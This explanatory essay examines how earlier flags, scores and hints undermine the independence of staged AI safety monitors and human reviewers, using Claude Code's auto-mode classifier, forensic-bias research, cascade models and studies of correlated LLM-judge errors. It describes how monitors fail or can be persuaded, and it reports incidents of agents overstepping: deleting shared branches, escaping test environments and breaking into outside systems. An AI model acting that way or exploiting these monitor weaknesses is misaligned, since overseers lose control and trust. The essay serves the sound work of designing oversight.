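# How earlier flags and hints affect the independence of AI safety monitors and reviewers

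## How an earlier flag reaches a monitor or reviewer

AI agents are programs that use large language models to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. They sometimes do damage in the process, so the companies that build them use monitors and reviewers to check the agents' work. A monitor is an AI system that reads another system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions and judges whether they are safe or correct. Reviewers are the people and organisations that judge an item after a monitor or alongside it.

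It is too expensive to run the best monitor on every action, let alone have a person review each one, so developers check in stages: a cheap filter checks everything, a stronger model reads what the filter picked out, a person decides the remaining cases, and an outside evaluator may later audit the whole system. A later monitor or reviewer often learns what an earlier one concluded about an item, even though each stage is supposed to be a fresh judgement. An upstream signal is any information about an earlier verdict, or about what the verdict ought to be, that reaches a monitor or reviewer before it gives its own. A flag is an upstream signal that marks the item as suspect. A blind verdict is one that a monitor or reviewer gives without seeing the upstream signal.

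Criminal justice has had this problem for longer. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) argues that police officers, forensic examiners, lawyers and judges are links in one chain and bias one another, an effect Dror calls a bias cascade. In the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, every check has holes, but an error gets through only where all the holes line up, which should be rare. Dror argues that the bias cascade makes them line up in policing and the courts.

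### One deletion, four checks

Probes are the filters that need the least computation. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it writes. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input, so no second model has to read the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot conversations that could lead to serious harm. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the computation. They were still too weak to use alone. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones.

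A probe used as a first filter can run at a much looser setting, because a false alarm then leads only to a second look. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning in Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give out dangerous information. In one version, a small language model passed about a tenth of all traffic to a larger classifier, which the designers had set to flag only about one ordinary conversation in a thousand when it ran by itself. So most of what the filter flags is probably harmless, and anyone who later sees such a flag should give it little weight.

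The coding agent Claude Code, also from Anthropic, has a staged check that the company describes in unusual detail. By default, the agent used to ask its user before running commands or changing files. In a newer setting, auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve those actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a body of code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

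Fixed rules let through file reads and edits inside the project folder, so many actions never reach the classifier, but a deletion on a shared server does. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch) first acts as a fast filter, answering yes or no in a single token under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the filter blocks the deletion, the classifier goes over the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides. If this second pass also blocks the deletion, the agent receives the refusal with the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

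Anthropic says that both passes of the classifier receive only the user's messages and the agent's commands from the session. The company removes the agent's own prose because an agent could persuade the classifier by writing that the user had "implicitly approved" the deletion. It also removes tool results, which can contain hidden hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried putting this material back, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions like this one.

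Anthropic does not disclose the two details that matter most for the independence of the later verdicts. The first is the wording of the reasoning pass's final instruction, which is the only difference between that pass and the fast filter. The instruction may mention that a filter has already flagged the action, or it may only ask for careful thought. The second is what the person sees on the screen after the third block. It might show only the command, or it might include the classifier's reasons and the earlier refusals.

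On 10,000 real tool calls, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full pipeline blocked 0.4%. The reasoning pass overturned about 95% of the filter's false alarms, so it does not simply confirm every flag. On 52 real overeager actions, it also released some that the filter had rightly stopped, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. These published error rates don't show whether knowledge of the flag affects the verdicts. To test that, Anthropic would have to run the same actions with and without a mention of the flag.

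The fourth check was external. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that worked. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had never shared. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Withholding some attacks kept Anthropic blind to that part of the test. Anthropic does not report whether Apollo knew the earlier error rates or suspected weak spots before it began, so it is less clear how blind Apollo was to Anthropic's views. Outside evaluators do receive such material. When the evaluation organisation METR reviewed one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the documents it received included an internal review of the same report.

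Auto mode acts before a command runs. Anthropic also checks its own staff's use of agents afterwards, through a pipeline with more points where one stage can pass a signal to the next. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), one monitor reviews the agents' outputs. A second monitor, which also sees the prompts, reviews everything the first one flagged, plus random samples of other traffic. A further stage discards 95% of the second monitor's flags and summarises the rest, and researchers then read about 50 sessions a week by hand. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the same design was still in use in August 2026, with a newer model as the second monitor.

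The second monitor receives both flagged and randomly sampled sessions, so it could judge them without knowing which are which. Anthropic does not state whether the monitor can tell them apart. The researchers at the end of the process are not blind to earlier judgments, because they work from summaries that a model wrote to highlight the most concerning actions.

### The forms a signal takes

A score on a screen is the obvious case, but an upstream signal can take less visible forms:

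- A number: a probe's score of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, printed above the conversation.
- A label: the word "block" from the fast filter.
- A tool's report: a line from a code scanner stating that it found no vulnerabilities in the patch under review.
- A reference answer: the official solution, handed to a monitor that has to judge whether someone else's proof is sound.
- A statement about who wrote the item: a note that a senior engineer, or another copy of the monitor's own model, produced the code.
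- A tip from another party: OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a sealed test environment, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts.
- The mere fact of referral: a case that lands on a reviewer's desk when most cases do not.

A reference answer is closely analogous to a suspect's fingerprint in forensic work. Dror recommends that a fingerprint examiner study and document the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's, because an examiner who has the suspect's print in mind tends to look for it in the evidence. The wording of a question can have the same effect, so a witness watching a video should be asked "can you identify anyone?" rather than "can you identify this person?"

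Referral is the hardest signal to remove because it remains even when a designer deletes every score and label. How much it reveals depends on how often it happens. When Claude Code routinely asked for permission, a prompt carried almost no information, and users approved 97% of them. Under auto mode, the system prompts the user after repeated blocks, so the prompt itself reveals the classifier's verdict.

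Some of this influence is legitimate. A scanner's report may rest on tests that the later judge cannot repeat, so a judge who ignores it loses evidence. A bare "block" gives no detail about the case, but it can still be informative if the filter has a good record.

### Two meanings of independence

People who call a second check independent may mean that the judge has not seen the earlier signal, or that the judge's errors are unrelated to those of the earlier stage. An engineer can establish the first by looking at what goes into the prompt or onto the screen. Establishing the second takes a set of cases with known answers and a count of how often both judges get the same case wrong. The second kind of independence determines how much the check adds, since two checks with unrelated misses let through only the product of their miss rates.

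Reviewers who don't see each other's verdicts can still make the same mistakes. Anthropic's tests of auto mode contain an example, though the company did not present it as one. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers, who did not see the auto mode classifier's verdicts, refused 143 times (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%) and 137 of the 937 that it caught (about 15%). If the errors were unrelated, the two rates would have been roughly equal. Presumably some commands look more innocent than others to both people and models.

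The two checks are likely to miss more of the same cases when they share a model, as the fast filter and the reasoning pass do. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A second copy with the same training may well make the same mistake, with or without a flag.

A monitor can also take over an agent's error from the text it checks. In 2026 Anthropic studied several incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic ran the records through newer monitors that read an agent's reasoning. They missed the Mythos 5 incident, which no earlier stage had cleared, because the agent's reasoning persuaded them too.

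In other cases, a judge sees the earlier signal and still makes different errors from its source. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in the environments where it trains its models, and people then decide whether each flag is correct. Anthropic found that these reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A better case would be a reviewer who sees the monitor's score but checks it against network logs that the monitor never had.

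The cascade that McKenzie and colleagues built comes close to having both kinds of independence. When the probe's score is uncertain, a language model scores the conversation from scratch, and the system then averages the two scores. The probe's score therefore affects the final verdict but not the language model's score. The combination did better than either part alone, even where the language model was weaker than the probe. McKenzie and colleagues take this as a sign that the two make different types of errors.

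### What a signal can do to a judge

Psychologists call the pull of a previously seen value on a person's judgement anchoring, and it occurs even when the value is uninformative. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

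A classifier's score is more informative than a random number, so a reviewer who moves towards it may be acting sensibly. The problem is deference, which means changing a verdict towards the signal when the item's own evidence does not justify the change.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice and to miss what the machine did not flag. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named it in the 1990s, in research on computer aids like those in aircraft cockpits. With Mark Burdick, they later compared people who flew a simulated flight with a very reliable but imperfect aid to people who flew it without one. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its advice even when their instruments contradicted it.

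Missed events matter as much as bad advice, because the absence of a flag can act as a false assurance, an upstream signal that wrongly marks something as safe. For example, the monitor in Anthropic's after-the-fact pipeline flagged two incidents in which a model had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the next stage filtered them out, so the pipeline never brought them to a researcher.

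Two terms from signal detection theory help describe how an earlier flag or hint affects a monitor or reviewer. Sensitivity is how well it tells bad items from good ones, regardless of how readily it flags them. The criterion is how much evidence it requires before it flags an item. If two reviewers have the same sensitivity but one requires less evidence, that reviewer will catch more bad items but also raise more false alarms.

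In auto mode, the fast filter is instructed to err on the side of blocking, which gives it a low criterion. The reasoning pass raises the criterion, so misses go up as false alarms go down. Under the theory's usual assumptions, raising the criterion enough to cut false alarms to 0.4% would by itself have pushed misses to around 40%. The pipeline's actual miss rate was 17%, so the extra reasoning seems to have improved sensitivity as well, though the miss rates come from only 52 actions. A flag shown to a human reviewer could have either effect. It might improve sensitivity by directing attention to the one line that matters, or it might just lower the criterion, making the reviewer quicker to condemn anything flagged.

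## What a second check adds when it has seen the first

A second check is useful to the extent that its verdict ought to change what people believe about an item. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, puts a number on this. It is easiest to use with odds. If 1 action in 100 is bad, the odds that any given action is bad are 1 to 99. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the action is bad, divided by the probability of seeing it if the action is good:

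odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds. With two pieces of evidence, we can multiply the odds by each ratio in turn if the pieces are conditionally independent, meaning that among bad actions, and separately among good ones, knowing the first doesn't help predict the second.

In a hypothetical pipeline, 100 of 10,000 actions are bad. A filter flags 90% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones, so it sends 90 bad actions and 495 good ones to the second check. The flag's likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so a flag raises the odds that an action is bad from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%.

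A reviewer now judges those 585 actions without knowing they were flagged, perhaps because they are mixed in with unflagged ones. The reviewer upholds the flags on 80% of the bad actions and 10% of the good ones, which gives 72 bad and, on average, 49.5 good. This second verdict has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the odds that a flagged action is bad to 144:99, so 59% of the upheld flags are right.

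### More agreement, less evidence

Suppose the reviewer sees the flag first and, because of it, upholds half of the flags they would otherwise have cleared. I chose half to keep the arithmetic simple, and finding the rate for a real monitor would take experiments. The reviewer then upholds the flags on 81 bad actions and about 272 good ones, so only 23% of upheld flags are right. The likelihood ratio of an upheld flag drops from 8 to 1.6.

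Meanwhile, the reviewer agrees with the filter on 60% of the flagged actions, up from 21%. The value of a second verdict depends on how much more often the reviewer upholds flags on bad actions than on good ones, and that gap has nearly closed. A manager who judged the pipeline by its agreement rate would wrongly conclude that it had improved.

The reviewer who gives way catches nine more bad actions. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a blind reviewer with the same sensitivity could also catch 81 bad actions by lowering their criterion, and would uphold far fewer flags on good actions, only 99.

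| Reviewer | Bad actions upheld (of 90) | Good actions upheld (of 495) | Upheld flags that are right | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 72 | 49.5 | 59% | 21% |
| Blind, with a lower criterion | 81 | 99 | 45% | 31% |
| Gives way to the flag half the time | 81 | 272 | 23% | 60% |

A reviewer that gives way at random fails to clear some actions it would otherwise have cleared, and which ones has nothing to do with the actions themselves. The clearances it still gives are therefore as informative as before. About 4% of cleared actions are bad in both the first row and the last, although the last row has half as many clearances.

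Seeing the first check's result does the most damage when the second check was very reliable to begin with. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, considers a fingerprint examiner who wrongly declares a match once in 10,000 comparisons. If knowing that the suspect confessed raises that rate to once in 1,000, a reported match loses 90% of its value as evidence, other things being equal.

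### Counting the same flag twice

A flag can distort the final estimate even when the reviewer uses it correctly, because the system may count it twice. A reviewer who sees the flag and knows the filter's record might start with odds of 1:99 that an action is harmful, multiply by 18 for the flag and by 8 for their own reading of the action, and correctly report a probability of 59%. If the system then treats the flag and the report as separate findings, it multiplies by 18 again and raises the probability to 96%. That figure implies that about 4 of every 100 such actions are harmless, when the actual number is 41.

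The mistake here was to assume that the reviewer's figure didn't already reflect the flag; neither the filter nor the reviewer did anything wrong. Thompson describes how the same error can happen in court. A fingerprint examiner who can't decide whether a smudged print matches hears that the suspect has confessed, and reports a match. The jury then hears about both the confession and the match, and treats them as independent evidence.

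Two checks can also bias each other. Josiah Sutton was wrongly convicted of rape based on the victim's identification and a DNA analyst's report that did not exclude him, and later DNA testing ruled him out. According to Thompson, the analyst knew of the identification before running the test, and the victim knew of the DNA result when she testified.

Double counting can also be partial, when two judges draw on overlapping material. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its reading as independent of their own, although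 both came from the same image. By the researchers' analysis, giving the AI too little weight would alone still have left them better off with it than without it, so the mistaken assumption of independence is needed to explain why the predictions made some of their diagnoses worse.

When a monitor reads the same transcript as an earlier filter, its own reading already captures some of what the filter's flag reflects. The monitor could therefore give the flag too much weight, even with exact figures for the filter's error rates.

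### When each judge follows the last

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates a further problem with long chains of checks, using two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A is very slightly more likely to be the better one. Of 100 people who arrive one after another, 99 have private information that favours B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person sees that choice, reckons that it cancels out their own information, and falls back on the slight initial preference for A. The second person would have chosen A whatever their own information was, so the third person learns nothing from that choice and faces the same problem, and this continues until all 100 have chosen A.

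*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named this effect an informational cascade, which begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own information. One of the paper's examples is a journal referee who learns that two other journals have already rejected a submission.

In their simplest model, good and bad items are equally common, and each judge's private reading of the item is correct with probability p. Judges see the earlier verdicts but not the readings behind them, and toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two verdicts agree, the third judge should follow them even against their own reading. The first verdict reveals one reading, the second probably reflects another, and together they outweigh a single contrary one. Every later judge is in the same position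 as the third. The chance that the cascade settles on the correct verdict is

p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²)

When judges who are right 70% of the time give verdicts in sequence, each seeing the earlier ones, a cascade begins after only two verdicts in 79% of cases, and that cascade is correct 75% of the time. A hundred such judges therefore do only slightly better than one. If nine of them voted without seeing each other's verdicts, and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right 90% of the time.

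In the model, upgrading the first stage of a pipeline can make the whole pipeline less accurate. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that if the first judge is even slightly more accurate than the rest, every later judge should always defer to the first. If the first judge is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, the whole chain is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when all the judges were equally accurate.

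A cascade can begin as early as the second stage if a missed attack does enough harm. In the worked pipeline, an action that the filter flags but the reviewer would clear on their own reading is still bad about one time in 26. If a missed attack does more than 25 times the harm of a false alarm, the reviewer's best decision is to uphold every flag, whatever their own reading. That may be the right policy, but the second check then adds nothing, so the organisation could skip it.

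These models assume that judges reason perfectly, which neither people nor language models do, but the remedies they suggest don't depend much on that assumption. Cascades arise because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it was. If later judges can see the evidence each earlier judge saw, their shared evidence keeps growing, and they eventually settle on the truth. Verdicts on a fine scale, such as a probability, usually prevent a cascade as well. Banerjee shows that the whole group can gain if the first few people have to choose without seeing anyone else's choice. Another remedy is to have junior judges vote first so that they can't follow their elders, as the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, did.

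### The case for using the flag

Bayes' rule gives no reason to discard evidence. Suppose the filter in the worked example also gives a score. Of its 585 flags, 90 have high scores and 495 have low scores, and 45 actions in each group are bad. After the blind reviewer clears an action, the chance that it is bad is still 18% if it scored high, but 2% if it scored low. Letting both through based only on the reviewer's decision ignores a more than eightfold difference in risk that the filter had already detected.

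The case is even stronger when the flag comes with facts the reviewer lacks. In the radiology experiment, the AI's predictions did not help radiologists on average, but the patient's clinical history did. The AI had no access to that history.

The US National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* gives a test for separating facts like these from opinions. Information is relevant to an examiner's task if it helps them judge how probable the physical evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, or if it were false. The surface a fingerprint came from is relevant because a curved surface can distort the print. A confession is not relevant because, although it makes it more likely that the suspect left the print, it has no bearing on how closely the ridges match.

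The same test works for an AI agent that is about to delete some branches of code. Knowing that the branches are on a shared server helps a reviewer understand what the command would do. An earlier classifier's bare "block" verdict may be good evidence, but it doesn't help the reviewer understand the command. It belongs in the prior odds, where whoever combines the results can add it.

Whether the reviewer should combine the evidence depends on how their verdict will be used. In what Thompson calls the criminalist's paradox, an examiner who takes the confession into account is more likely to be right about the print but makes it harder for the jury to reach the truth. A doctor who makes the final diagnosis should use everything available, but a specialist's reading of one scan is more useful to that doctor if the other results haven't influenced it. Thompson cites a study of heart scans in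 which specialists who knew the patient's other results raised many more false alarms.

By this reasoning, a person who alone decides whether to stop a deletion should know about the flag, but a reviewer whose verdicts are used to measure the filter should not. In the worked example, 15% of the filter's flags are correct. The reviewer who defers to the flag half the time would estimate 60%, and the blind reviewer would estimate 21%.

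One reviewer can serve both purposes by recording a blind verdict, then seeing the flag, then making the final decision. The blind verdict keeps its likelihood ratio of 8 when combined with other evidence, and the final decision uses all the available information. Some DNA laboratories already examine the crime-scene sample first, the order Dror recommends for fingerprints. However, the reviewer has to judge each item twice, and makes the first judgement without any useful pointers from the flag.

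### Blind judges that make the same mistakes

All the calculations for the blind reviewer assumed that their errors had nothing to do with the filter's. Hiding the flag does not make that true. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for the shortfall, written for an AI that produces code and another that checks it. It applies equally well to two checks on the same action:

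chance that both miss = product of their average miss rates + covariance of their miss rates

The covariance is positive when items that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other. Say that half of the 100 bad actions are well disguised. The filter misses 20% of these and the reviewer misses 40%, but both catch all the rest, so their average miss rates are still 10% and 20%. If both check every action, 4 bad actions get past the pair, compared with 2 if their errors were unrelated. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view also loses this kind of independence.

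*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of how far the mistakes of two AI models overlap. Raw agreement is a poor guide because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. CAPA divides the models' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so it is 0 for models with unrelated errors. It counts different wrong answers as disagreement and also accounts for how confident each model was.

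The researchers applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. In a second experiment, nine models judged whether other models' written answers were correct, without seeing the official solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Part of the reason was that these models also tended to be more accurate, but the link remained for every judge after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

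In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) tested 28 models on work closer to what monitors do. The models approved or rejected items in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to maths problems, reviewing code, and telling true answers from popular misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, for a total of 174,384 votes, and no model saw another's vote. The correlation between open-weight models from different families was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. (This is the correlation between the hidden scores that the researchers assume lie behind each yes or no, and it is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves.) Repeated votes by the same model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00, so a majority of three runs was hardly better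 than a single run.

Correlation at that level limits how much voting can reduce errors. In a simplified version of their model, where every judge is right with probability p and every pair has correlation ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large committee is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For judges who are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, this is about 14%, compared with 20% for one judge, so an unlimited number of extra judges would remove less than a third of the errors. Choosing models from different families may not help much either. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors on bad items.

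We can also express the loss as an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the actual number and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found them worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and those people often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But Kohli adjusted for how divided people were on each question, and this explained only a small part of the shortfall.

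Newer and stronger models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. The errors of strong and weak models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small open models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strongest models alone did better, at 93.3%. A weak monitor can therefore supply information that a strong one lacks, but a simple vote may not use that information well.

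Letting the judges confer does not remove the errors they share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that nobody could look up, working in teams of up to thirty copies of the same model. Averaging the answers of thirty copies typically cut the error by 1.7%. The copies then saw one another's answers and revised their own over further rounds of debate. This reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged.

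## Measuring how far a signal moves a verdict

When a monitor upholds a filter's wrong flag, it may have deferred to the flag or made the same mistake independently. Researchers can rarely tell which from a working pipeline's records, because the items the filter misjudges are often ones the monitor would have misjudged anyway. They can find out by showing the monitor the same item several times, changing only the upstream signal, and comparing the verdicts.

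### Setting up the comparison

Take a monitor that decides whether an agent's commands are safe to run. The researcher collects commands with known answers, some safe and some unsafe, and runs the monitor on them under these conditions:

| Condition | What the monitor gets besides the command | Explanation it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | (baseline) |
| Neutral note | A note of the same length, in the same place, with no verdict in it | Any extra text changes the verdict |
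| Second look | Its own blind verdict and a request to reconsider | The monitor changes its mind whenever someone asks again |
| True signal | A correct verdict from an earlier check | Any earlier verdict, right or wrong, has the same effect |
| False assurance | A note that an unsafe command is safe | Signals only ever make the monitor stricter |
| False alarm | A note that a safe command is unsafe | Signals only ever make the monitor more lenient |

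The neutral note matters because text can affect a model through its length and form alone. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested how easily a user's objection makes commercial models change a moral verdict. A written rationale under the verdict made some models slightly less likely to change it, but filler of the same length had much of the same effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) had no neutral note. The study gave AI judges random earlier scores, but the same block of text also contained an attempt number, so the drop in grades could not be attributed to the score alone, as the paper acknowledges.

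In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had monitors reconsider their verdicts on solutions to physics problems. Each monitor first gave a blind verdict, then got it back with either the official answer or only an invitation to review it. Subtracting the changes made without the answer from those made with it gives the effect of the answer.

The researcher should choose at random which commands get a false signal. A real filter's false assurances cluster on well-disguised attacks, which the monitor would often miss even without a signal, so comparing them with other commands would attribute to the signal misses that come from the attacks' difficulty. Random assignment prevents this error, but it also puts many false assurances on blatantly dangerous commands, where the monitor can easily tell that the assurance is wrong. The experiment may therefore understate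 how much the monitor defers to a real filter's mistakes.

Testing only false claims of success, or only false claims of failure, can mislead, because studies differ on which does more damage. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges of other agents' work and found that false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than matching claims of success on four of five datasets. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found the opposite when models audited code for security flaws, with false assurances doing more damage. The position of the signal also has to stay fixed, because in *Grounded but Not Immune* a claim midway through the record shifted verdicts about half as much as one in the system prompt or the last message.

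A person who has already judged an item can't judge it blind again, so experiments on people need different groups. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair came with a random "same person" or "different people" decision from a fictional algorithm, and two versions of the survey gave each pair opposite decisions. Frequent false signals can teach people to distrust the source. In the second study, 69% of participants said beforehand that they would trust an algorithm to identify someone, but only about half said so after a short series of photographs, although nobody had told them which decisions were wrong.

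### Why better accuracy with true signals proves little

A monitor usually scores better when it sees correct signals, but it could get the same gain by copying them. In the earlier worked example, the filter flagged 90% of bad actions and 5% of good ones, while the blind reviewer flagged 80% and 10%. A reviewer who ignored the actions and repeated the filter's verdicts would therefore catch more bad actions and raise fewer false alarms than the blind reviewer, but would add nothing to the filter's check.

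Yeadon and colleagues calculated that a rule that only compares final answers, flagging any physics solution whose answer differs from the official one, would score 89%, averaged over faulty and sound solutions. Their monitors averaged 80% when shown the official answer. The rule doesn't check the reasoning, so it misses every solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step. To test judgement, a researcher needs items like those, where the signal doesn't reveal the verdict, or items where the signal is false.

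### Counting changed verdicts

The simplest measure is the total shift:

total shift = mean verdict with the signal − mean verdict blind

If a flag counts as 1 and a clearance as 0, the mean verdict is the share of items flagged. The reviewer in the worked example, who deferred to the flag half the time, went from upholding 21% of the filter's flags to upholding 60%, a total shift of about 0.4. This figure combines good and bad changes, since 9 of the extra flags were right and about 223 were wrong. It can also be zero when a signal changes many verdicts, if equal numbers change in each direction.

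The induced-error rate counts only the harm:

induced-error rate = items right when blind but wrong with a false signal / items right when blind

For that reviewer the rate is 50%. For a commercial model that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested on real business messages, it was 17 out of 167, or about 10%. The denominator is the number of verdicts the judge gets right when blind, so it changes with the judge. If a new prompt makes a model less accurate when blind, there are fewer correct verdicts for the signal to overturn, and those are probably on easier cases. The rate also leaves out any wrong verdicts that the signal corrects.

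A second check exists largely to catch the first one's mistakes, which suggests another measure:

correction rate = earlier errors that the judge puts right / all earlier errors

The blind reviewer corrected 90% of the filter's false alarms, and the reviewer who saw the flag corrected 45%. A reviewer who overturned every flag would correct 100%, so this rate needs to be reported with the share of correct flags that the reviewer overturns.

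*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares each blind answer with the answer given after a user's opinion, separately for correct and incorrect opinions. In each case, verdicts can change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which gives four rates. A judge that changes from right to wrong after seeing a correct opinion, or from wrong to right after seeing an incorrect one, can't be deferring to the user. Those two rates give a rough idea of how often verdicts change for other reasons.

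What the judge learned also matters. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines unsupported yielding as giving up a correct answer when a user objects without new information, and rational updating as correcting a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. A monitor that never changed its verdict would score perfectly on avoiding unsupported yielding but zero on rational updating.

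Where verdicts are numbers, psychologists who study how people take advice use a ratio:

weight of advice = (final verdict − blind verdict) / (signal − blind verdict)

Suppose a monitor rates a command's risk at 0.3 blind, then sees a signal of 0.9 and changes its rating to 0.6. Its weight of advice is 0.5. A monitor that ignores the signal scores 0, and one that adopts it scores 1. The ratio is undefined when the signal equals the blind verdict and erratic when the two are close. If the blind verdict is 0.88, the signal 0.90 and the final verdict 0.92, the ratio is 2, although the change may be noise.

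If the two judges are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging is sensible, so a weight of 0.5 is not necessarily deference. To tell whether a judge moved too far, we need to know how far it should have moved. If a judge reports probabilities and the signal adds to the evidence it has already used, then under Bayes' rule the natural logarithm of its odds should change by the natural logarithm of the signal's likelihood ratio. The filter's flag has a likelihood ratio of 18, so it should raise the log odds by 2.89.

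*Represented but misread* (2026) applies a similar benchmark to language models that are told what share of texts belongs to a category, then classify texts. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should increase the log odds of that category by ln 16, or 2.77. In base models, which have learned only to predict text, the log odds rose by 6% to 51% of that amount. A judge can therefore be influenced by a signal and still give it too little weight.

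### Sensitivity and criterion

None of these measures shows whether a signal made a judge worse at telling bad items from good ones or only quicker to flag. Signal detection theory separates the two. In its standard model, each item gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is bad, and the judge flags it if that amount passes a threshold. The evidence follows one bell curve for good items and another, of the same width, for bad ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the usual formulas to language models:

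d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The hit rate is the share of bad items the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good items it flags. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(10%) is −1.282. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves, and is 0 for a judge that can't tell bad items from good ones. The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves. It is positive for a judge reluctant to flag and negative for one quick to flag.

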